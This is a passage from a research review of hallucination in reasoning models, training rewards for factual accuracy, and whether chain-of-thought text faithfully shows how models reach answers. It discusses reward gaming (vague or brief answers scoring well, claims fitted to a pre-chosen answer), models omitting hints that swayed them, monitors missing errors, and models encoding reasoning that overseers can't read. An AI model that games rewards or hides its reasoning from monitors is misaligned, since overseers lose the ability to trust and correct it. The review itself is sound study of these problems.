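| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, nearly always recognised that a term might not exist when asked directly. But when the question assumed the term existed, it often made up a meaning or a date. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. Their data can't show that reasoning training is responsible, because neither of the reasoning models they name has a matched counterpart without that training. Gemma 3 12B, which they count as a non-reasoning model,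 did worse than either reasoning model on most of these questions.

The two rows for GPT-OSS-20B are a fairer comparison, because only the amount of thinking differs. More thinking went with fewer hallucinations for every type of question. But Jung and Gonen counted only the runs in which the model finished its answer, and at medium effort it often ran out of space before finishing. If that happened mostly on questions it would have got wrong, leaving out those runs exaggerates the improvement.

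Frequent abstention isn't always a sign of good judgment. Qwen 2.5 7B also declined relatively often when asked about real things. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand, they found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them. They also note that commercial chatbots often decline such questions after a web search finds nothing. A hallucination rate measured with search is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do without it.

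### Why reasoning training could lead to more false answers

Outcome rewards favour guessing, as accuracy scores do. With GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, these rewards can make declining less likely but not more likely. If a model declines in seven of eight attempts and guesses correctly in the eighth, the guess scores above the group's average and the refusals score below it, so training makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, all eight attempts score zero and nothing changes. Abstention fell during Tülu's reinforcement learning, as we would expect from this.

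Li and Ng also argue that it is hard for a model to learn from rare successes. If it answers correctly once in a hundred attempts, it learns nothing from the 99 failures and changes a lot after the one success, so training is unstable. The model also has to keep trying varied answers, many of them false. As in STaR, it learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. This last point explains why training may fail to remove a false belief, but not why it would create one. Li and Ng's remedy is to reward the model for steps that agree with supplied evidence.

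Yao and colleagues looked for faults in the reasoning that led to wrong answers. In one, which they call flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. DeepMath-Zero, trained with rewards alone, did this when asked for a line from a television series. It repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space. In the other, the answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled model, asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and then answered Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

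Repetition and contradiction explain only a minority of the errors. A judge model found repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and a contradiction in 4.6%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full sequence of training, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

Yao and colleagues also suggest that incomplete training makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but widened from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which was trained by imitation. They also trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. Nine of the ten accuracies they report for this classifier are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, probably because of a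 copying error, so that result is weak evidence.

The imitation results are most relevant to thought-augmented training, which also copies a teacher. Rewards can't directly explain why students trained by imitation abstain less. A more likely cause is that distillation typically uses only complete and correct solutions, so every trace the student is trained on ends in an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect a similar problem with Tülu's fine-tuning data, which seems to contain few questions with missing context.

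Thoughts added to web pages needn't have this bias, because a teacher can write that a report leaves out the number of patients. Whether the student then hallucinates less probably depends on how many of the thoughts it learns from end by noting that information is missing.

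## Can a model be trained to reason factually?

An outcome reward is the same whether the statements in a model's reasoning are true or false. Several groups have therefore rewarded truth directly, by checking single sentences, whole passages or the model's stated confidence. Their models made fewer false statements, in one case far fewer. Most of the improvement seems to come from the feedback, because it also helped a model that wrote no thoughts.

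### Checking each sentence against evidence

In ordinary GRPO, every token of an attempt gets the same credit or blame. Li and Ng's variant, FSPO, can vary this from sentence to sentence. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the answer.

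The total determines whether the attempt did better or worse than others in its group. FSPO then makes supported sentences more likely even in a bad attempt, and contradicted sentences less likely even in a good one. Suppose a model is asked which sea the river through Vienna flows into. It answers "the Adriatic", and its attempt is one unit worse than the group's average.

| Sentence in the reasoning | Evidence | Update with GRPO | Update with FSPO |
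|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna lies on the Danube. | supports it | −1 | +1 |
| The Danube flows into the Adriatic. | contradicts it | −1 | −1 |
| Let me make sure. | neither | −1 | −1 |

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts, with Wikipedia passages as evidence, and on 8,000 mathematics problems, for which they rewarded only the answer. The next table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers before and after training. HalluQA is a Chinese test similar to TruthfulQA.

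| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

The models also improved at mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B-Base rising from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. On HaluEval, all three started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain there probably comes from giving readable answers more often. But the first model's score of 83.0% is far above chance, so it must also have become better at telling true answers from false ones.

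Some of these gains may come from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. To check, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with the answer reward alone, and again with the sentence scores in the reward but without the exceptions for single sentences. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout training. They show these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to read, but the results are good evidence that the factual checks contribute to the gains.

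The models probably didn't learn many new facts. Two thousand factual questions cover very little of the material in TruthfulQA, and training on 4,000 or 8,000 gave no further improvement on HaluEval. More likely, the models learned to prefer statements they could support. Some may also have learned to be evasive, since an answer such as "I don't know" normally counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, and the main results don't show how informative the answers were.

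### False claims about molecules

A checking model can be wrong about whether a passage supports a sentence, but a program can check some claims about chemistry exactly. If a model writes that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, the program can look for that group of atoms in the molecule's structure. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used such a program to check claims made by one family of models at successive stages of training. They counted a claim as false if the group did not appear in the question, the molecule the model gave as its answer, or the reference answer, if the task had one.

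| Stage of training | False claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.7 |
| After fine-tuning on chemistry with written reasoning | 22.1 |
| After rewards for right answers (the released model, Chem-R) | 22.6 |
| After rewards for true claims as well | 4.3 |

Fine-tuning is the stage most like thought-augmented training, and it removed about a third of the false claims. It also taught the model chemistry, so the reasoning format may not have caused the reduction. Rewarding right answers made no further difference, as we would expect if right answers don't depend on true claims. When Chem-R had to find a molecule from a description, about 31% of its exactly right answers came with at least one false claim, and false claims were nearly as common in the reasoning for right answers as for wrong ones.

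In the last stage, a right answer earned its reward only if the reasoning contained no false claims. When the reward consisted only of its four weighted parts, a right answer was worth 0.4. If the reasoning included even one invented group, the model lost that 0.4 and also received a separate penalty for hallucination.

A model could avoid false claims by making no claims, so the researchers also rewarded it for true claims about up to five different groups. If it made no false claims, it earned 0.08 for correctly naming one group and 0.4 for correctly naming five. Performance on the chemistry tasks didn't fall. Depending on the type of task, 84% to 91% of the reasoning traces contained no false claims that the program could detect.

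The drop to 4.3% probably overstates the improvement. The same program supplied the rewards and measured the result, and it ignores claims in wording it doesn't recognise. It also accepts a claim that matches the model's own answer, even if that answer is wrong. A model can therefore score well by choosing a molecule early and then describing it. The share of responses with the complete answer already written in the reasoning rose from 14% to 22%, and Li, Ren and colleagues warn that this may be a shortcut. They also trained the model only once.

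Rewarding true claims made the sentences a chemist would read more accurate, but the model's answers didn't depend on them more. The researchers took correct responses in which the model had drafted part of a molecule in its reasoning, replaced the names of chemical groups with wrong ones, and had the model answer again. This made 5.7% of Chem-R's answers wrong, but only 1.8% of the answers from the model rewarded for true claims. Replacing the drafted structure with a wrong one made 11.4% of Chem-R's answers wrong and 31.9% of the rewarded model's, so the rewarded model relied more on its drafts.

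### A factual judge without thoughts

If factual feedback matters more than written thoughts, it should also help a model that doesn't write any. Tan and colleagues tested this separately in their paper on thinking mid-training. They gave a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters the beginning of a web document and had it write 16 continuations of 128 tokens each. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, compared each continuation with the real one and gave it 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. A second score measured general quality. Training then made the best continuation more likely and the worst one less likely.

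Tan and colleagues report that the average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. Their paper also describes having a teacher rewrite the training text, but they didn't do that in this experiment, so the gain came from the judge. A control model that continued training on plain text from the same corpus scored 44.0, and the relative gain over that control is about 31%.

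The average combines several kinds of score, including comparisons with the original model in which 50 means a tie, so the 31% figure doesn't mean that the model made 31% fewer false statements. gpt-oss-120b judged both the training and most of the tests, so the model may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. The gains were smaller on the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, which need no judge. The model scored 27.7% on one and 42.5% on the other, compared with 21.5% and 35.5% for the control. These gains still show that feedback on facts can make a model more truthful without any written reasoning.

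### Scoring well by saying less

A judge that checks only for faults can give a high score to text with no content. Tan and colleagues saw an extreme case in their safety experiments when they fine-tuned the model on its own continuations without a judge. It ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which scored 99.5% for safety but won only 2.0% of quality comparisons. The factuality judge was instructed to ignore off-topic or odd content as long as it was plausible, so without the second score for quality, vague text could have received full marks.

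Long answers raise the same problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, use a score for long answers that counts how much a model says as well as how much of it is true. If an answer makes $C$ claims and a web search supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims in an answer. Suppose $K$ is 20. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.8. An answer with only five claims, all of them supported, scores 0.4, even though it contains nothing false.

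This protection depends on how $K$ is chosen. If $K$ is the median number of claims in the model's own answers, a model that always makes five claims has a target of five, so its brief answers score 1 if they contain no errors. In the tests by Wang, Xu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 81.1 to 85.0, while the average number of claims fell from 16 to 13. Their method raised the score only to 83.3 but increased the number of claims to 19, so a reader who wants fuller answers might prefer it despite the lower score.

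Training on such a measure has the same weakness as testing with it, so a factual reward for long answers also needs to reward content. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

### Right answers that the model discards

Sometimes a model mentions the right answer in its reasoning and then gives a different one. Wang, Xu and colleagues built MR-ALIGN to reduce such cases by changing the pattern of the reasoning, without checking the facts in it. They ran Qwen3-8B on short factual questions with thinking on and off. They counted 4,830 reasoning traces as helpful, because the model was right only with thinking on, and 2,143 as harmful, because it was right only with thinking off.

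Other language models then labelled each paragraph of reasoning with one or two of 15 activities, such as recalling information, comparing options, backtracking or checking. The researchers used these labels to estimate how often one activity follows another. Training makes helpful traces more likely and harmful ones less likely, and gives more weight to steps that are typical of their group. For example, if synthesis follows recall 30% of the time in helpful traces but 20% of the time overall, that step in a helpful trace gets a weight of 1.5.

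The table shows results on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and SciQ, a set of school science questions. An answer counts as right only if it also appears in the reasoning. A mismatch means the right answer appears in either the reasoning or the final answer, but not both.

| Qwen3-8B with thinking on | NQ-Open, right (%) | NQ-Open, mismatch (%) | SciQ, right (%) | SciQ, mismatch (%) |
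|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.1 | 9.9 | 67.1 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | 34.4 | 8.6 | 68.2 | 13.4 |
| Same data, all steps weighted equally | 35.5 | 8.7 | 69.3 | 12.6 |
| MR-ALIGN | 37.3 | 7.2 | 70.7 | 11.7 |
| No further training, with web search | 62.8 | 8.4 | 75.3 | 9.0 |

MR-ALIGN improved both measures, and the comparison with equal weights shows that the pattern of reasoning contributed 1.9 points on NQ-Open and 1.4 on SciQ. Web search contributed far more. Most of the answers on SimpleQA are facts the model doesn't know, and reasoning can't supply them, just as it can't supply a stranger's birthday. Training raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 4.5% to 5.1%, and search raised it to 66.4%.

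The mismatch rate includes more than discarded answers. A model may list the right name among several candidates without having much reason to choose it. Formatting also affects the rate. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a mismatch on 52.4% of SciQ questions, and ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 31.4%, so many of those cases were probably failures to answer in the requested form.

The method also seems fragile. Raising the weight on harmful traces from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced accuracy on NQ-Open to 31.7%, below the untrained model's. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, accuracy on SimpleQA didn't improve and truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell slightly.

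### Criticism after the text

The method closest to Westerberg's running evaluation is Tan and colleagues' post-thinking, in which a model writes a text and then a criticism of it. They applied it to safety, mathematics and confidence, but not to factual accuracy. The safety experiments are still relevant because they show what a model gains from copying a teacher's criticism.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model from the earlier experiments scored 91.1% on the safety tests after training in which a judge rewarded safe text. With training on criticism as well, it scored 94.6%. It reached 98.2% when it wrote eight continuations and used its own criticism to choose the safest. Tan and colleagues conclude that learning to criticise improves the text itself, even though the model writes the criticism afterwards.

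One of their controls casts doubt on that conclusion. On the hardest safety test, they compared a model trained on both the judge's rewards and the criticism with one trained on the rewards alone. The most likely continuation was safe 54.0% of the time with the criticism and 54.5% without it. When each model chose among eight continuations, the scores were 73.5% with the criticism and 47.5% without it. In this comparison, training on the criticism made the model better at choosing among its continuations but not at writing them.

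The criticism can also become worthless if the model learns to approve nearly everything. This happened as the model learned to write safer text, because more of the training examples ended in the verdict "safe". On a test set that was half unsafe, it flagged fewer than 10% of the texts. The researchers prevented this by training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Adding evaluative thoughts to web pages may require the same precaution, because if most pages are accurate, a student model can imitate its teacher well by always approving.

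In mathematics, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters and rewarded it for correctly judging its own solutions. It caught 80.6% of its wrong solutions on a set of olympiad problems. Its verdicts were most reliable when it substituted an answer back into the original equation. When it worked through the problem again instead, it could repeat the same mistake. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, its verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, about as good as a coin toss, and it tended to compare its answer with another guess of its own. This suggests that the method may work poorly for factual claims, such as dates, which can't be checked by substitution.

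### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model that can't check a fact may still know how likely it is to be right. To train this, Tan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B end its criticism with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with

$$\text{reward} = 1 - (c - r)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared difference is known as the Brier score. If a model is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 1, its average reward is 0.70. If it gives 0.5, the average is 0.75, and if it gives 0.7, the average is 0.79. No other value does better, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of success. Without the square the incentive would be different. A reward of $1 - |c - r|$ would average 0.70 for claiming certainty and only 0.58 for the honest 0.7.

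With this reward alone, a model could answer every question with nonsense, give a confidence of 0, and collect the full reward of 1 each time. The researchers therefore rewarded the solution separately for being correct. They rewarded the criticism for how accurate its confidence was, and compared it only with other criticisms of the same solution.

Tan and colleagues trained the model on mathematics problems, then used a confidence threshold of 0.5 to decide when it should decline to answer. The control model learned only from the reward for right answers and gave its confidence in response to a separate prompt. Across five benchmarks, the probability that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.84 with confidence training and 0.61 without it. The table gives the results for GPQA-Diamond, the only benchmark outside mathematics. Its last two columns follow from the accuracies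 they report.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | 49.9 | 44.9 | 5.2 |
| Rewards for right answers and for confidence | 49.7 | 36.4 | 13.9 |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, so it mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. The control had no practice in stating its confidence, which probably exaggerates the difference. Still, the study counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, unlike most of the studies of hallucination and reasoning.

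Added thoughts alone can't provide this kind of training, because they reflect the teacher's confidence and not the student's. Developers could add this training in a later stage, but for factual questions they would need correct answers to check the model's answers against. It is also unclear whether a model trained on mathematics would decline to guess a birthday it doesn't know.

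## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A reader can check whether a model's chain of thought makes sense, but can't tell from the text alone whether the model reached its answer that way. To find out, researchers change the question or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. They have found that the written reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer, although what it includes is usually informative. None of these experiments compares models trained with and without added thoughts, so they are only indirect evidence for Westerberg's claim.

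### Four meanings of "transparent"

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people often confuse. Suppose a model reads Westerberg's drug report, writes that the drug's real effect is only 8%, and then calls the benefit modest.

| Property | What it means in this example | How to test it |
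|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Readers can see the remark about the 8% | Check what the developer shows |
| Faithfulness | The network worked out the difference, and this led to the word "modest" | Find the difference in the network's activations and change it |
| Localizability | A small part of the network is responsible | Alter that part and see whether the conclusion changes as predicted |
| Monitorability | A reader can tell when the model has ignored the placebo group | Compare the reader's verdicts with a simple baseline on new cases |

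How well a model's reasoning can be monitored depends on the reader as well as the model. A pharmacologist, for example, might notice an omission that another language model misses. Some developers release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out hesitations and corrections that a reader would need.

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

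Li, Ma and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one property doesn't establish another. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that correlated with having identified a flaw. When they removed the variation along that direction, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests that the written analysis had some connection with the computation, but the evidence is weak because only 36 of the 59 pairs of verdicts were readable and the difference could be due to chance.

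Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but agreed with the human label only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched the human label 53% of the time. In one case, the model wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. All three judges accepted this, but the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it stop at the same null character, so the copies fit.

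The judges' failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, because they had everything they needed to assess it. The 42% probably understates their ability, since the researchers deliberately included many cases that a monitor gets wrong. A second jury of models from three companies separated correct analyses from the rest 71% of the time, against a baseline of 53%.

In the second study, the same model answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, a line claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. With the hint, it chose the professor's option on 112 questions, including 48 it had answered correctly without the hint. GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, correctly sorted 11 cases where the hint had changed the answer from 11 where it hadn't. It could have done this from the final answers alone, because the changed cases all ended in the professor's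 option and the others in the right one, so it remains unknown whether it used the reasoning.

To locate the hint's effect, the researchers copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured how much this restored the right answer's lead over the hinted one:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

If the lead is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, then $R$ is 0.5, meaning the copying undid half of the hint's effect. Seven tests of this kind failed to find a small set of places in the network that reliably carried the hint's influence. The influence may be spread across the network, or the method may be too crude to find it. Either way, the monitor's perfect score gives no evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful.

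### Planting a hint

The professor's opinion is an example of a hint used in a hint test, the most common way to measure faithfulness. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account should include the hint. If hints change 40 answers and the model mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the score is 25%.

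In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of adding biasing features to the prompt, such as worked examples in which the position of the answer follows a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the biased option, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39%.

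Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models from nine developers, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The five hints that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. A second method searched for telling phrases and sent unclear cases to three other judge models. The table shows how often each method counted the hint as acknowledged.

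| Hint | Answers changed | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Phrase search and three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained it by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

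Claude judged that the models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained little of the difference between models.

The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint because they count different things. If a model writes that the professor favours C, reasons about the question itself and settles on C, the phrase search counts the hint as acknowledged, but Claude may not if it judges that the reasoning doesn't depend on the hint. Young maintains that the models' ranking is stable under both methods, but Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh under Claude to first under the phrase search, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

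DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young's likely explanations include more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A score on a hint test therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

Chance may also have lowered some of the scores. Young compared single runs with and without a hint, so an unsure model could have switched to the hinted option for some other reason and had no influence to report. A sixth hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 switches. If a similar number of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were accidental, the model's acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50%, not 35.5%.

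Whether researchers search the reasoning or the final answer makes a bigger difference. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the model to select one option, which left little reason to discuss the hint in the final answer. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer misses most mentions of the hint.

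### What the hint test cannot show

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still accurately describe other things that influenced it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network combines many influences at once, and a few paragraphs of text can't list them all.

Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that a trace is faithful either. In the professor study by Li, Ma and colleagues, 73% of the traces selected for closer analysis mentioned the professor, but in most of these traces the hint hadn't changed the answer. A model may also report some influences more often than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

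The test also covers only questions where a planted clue changes the model's answer, so it can't measure how faithful the model's written reasoning is on ordinary questions. As models become harder to mislead with such clues, there are fewer cases to score.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 responses per question to try to show that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is often merely incomplete. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma 3 model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 responses on nearly 90% of the questions. But a model that mentions a hint in only 10% of its responses would mention it at least once in 16 responses 81% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but the responses that leave it out are no more informative. When the hint was a hidden tag or a marked option, sampling more responses hardly raised the share of questions on which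 the smaller models mentioned it.

### Changing the reasoning

The intervention test leaves the question alone and changes the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and had the model answer from the altered version. (The damaged-trace experiments described earlier altered the text that models were trained on, whereas here the model is already trained.)

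In the drug-trial example, changing the placebo figure in the model's reasoning from 15% to 5% should change its answer from 8 to 18 if the model uses that reasoning. If it still answers 8, it must have got the answer some other way, perhaps directly from the report. Cutting off the last steps of the reasoning shows whether the model needed them. Paraphrasing the reasoning should make no difference if the model uses the meaning of the words, so a changed answer suggests that it relied on the exact wording.

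Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of such changes varied widely between tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they also found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. Dependence is therefore an awkward measure of faithfulness, because a small model may be unable to use its reasoning and a large one may not need it for an easy question.

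*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests how often the answers of 16 models depend on an individual reasoning step. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the figure was less than 18%. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, it was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was 8% when they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and 55% on GSM8K maths problems. Their reasoning therefore looks unfaithful on the first task and much more faithful on the second, most likely because they can recognise a positive review without any reasoning.

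Zaman and Srivastava combined the two kinds of test to see whether a hint affects the answer through the reasoning, even if the model never mentions it. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. With $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer, they measured

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

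averaged over the questions. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written under its influence raises it to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. In this made-up case, most of the influence passes through the written reasoning.

The professor hint had a clear indirect effect for each of three small models on each of three sets of questions, even though the judge had found no mention of the professor in the reasoning. However, the judge missed about two-thirds of the mentions that people found, so some of this reasoning may have mentioned the hint.

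The result counts against the view that such reasoning is only an explanation added after the model has reached its answer. However, if a model selects arguments that favour the professor's option, those arguments can cause the answer without showing why the model selected them. A reader would see how the arguments led to the answer, but not that the model would have given different arguments if the professor had held a different opinion.

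### Predicting the next answer

An explanation is useful if it helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations do this, using 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained each answer. Another model, the predictor, received one patient's details and the first model's answer, then predicted the first model's answer for a second patient who differed in one or two features. The predictor did this once without the explanation and once with it.

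The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This gain was 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a score of about 35%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, every model had a positive score, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

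Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model by replacing them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is good evidence that they carry some information about the model that other models lack. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the original scores, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it. Part of the benefit also came from correcting the predictors, which too often predicted that the model would change its answer. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

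The average also includes bad cases, in which all five predictors read the explanation and still predicted the wrong answer. These made up 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average score on such dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

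These results concern explanations written for users, not chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues tested both for the Qwen models. The chains of thought also helped the predictors, but less than the explanations did, perhaps because they were more than five times as long and the model hadn't written them to explain anything. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations scored slightly higher and GPT-5.2's didn't clearly improve.

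### When the model has to write the steps down

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave the main reply to the pessimistic results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR accepts that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value, but its experiments suggest that the chain might still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. It proposes treating the chain as a scratchpad that helps the model with long or complicated work, rather than as the model's account of its own thinking. On this view, a model's failure to mention a professor's hint matters little, as long as the model has to write down the work that a monitor most needs to see.

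Whether a model has to write out the reasoning behind its answer depends on how difficult the task is. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by Chen and colleagues, points out that a model can use a hint with almost no reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its text. The commenter is more hopeful that written reasoning will be revealing when a problem needs many steps in sequence, such as working out how to deceive the people who train the model. The theory of fixed-depth networks and the contrast between judging reviews and solving word problems both support this distinction.

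The reply may not hold for stronger models, which can do more without writing and so may not need written steps for tasks that require them today. The steps also have to mean what they appear to mean, and Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text that a human monitor can't interpret. Even when the steps are necessary and readable, the monitor has to be able to judge them, which the jury in the security study often failed to do.

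The reply is less reassuring for thoughts added to ordinary web pages than for mathematics. A model that comments on a news story about a rediscovered pigeon could usually continue the story just as well without the comment, so the text may not show why the model writes what it does next.

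## Does training on thoughts make reasoning more transparent?

Nobody appears to have measured faithfulness in models trained on text with added thoughts. The groups that trained such models report benchmark scores and training loss. In the 100-billion-token experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model trained with thoughts had a much lower loss than the one trained without them, so the teacher's thoughts must be easier to predict than ordinary web text. A lower loss doesn't show whether the model uses its thoughts when it writes something else.

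Researchers could test whether training on thoughts makes reasoning more transparent without much new training, because matched pairs of models trained with and without added thoughts already exist. They could run the hint test and the intervention test on both models in a pair. For now, the claim is supported only by an argument and by experiments with other kinds of model.

### The argument from imitation

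The argument for transparency is that models pick up the habits of their training text, so a model trained on text that always comes with thoughts should write out its own thoughts by default. But the argument also assumes that these thoughts cause what the model does next. The training loss doesn't require that, because the model can learn to write thoughts and to predict the text separately.

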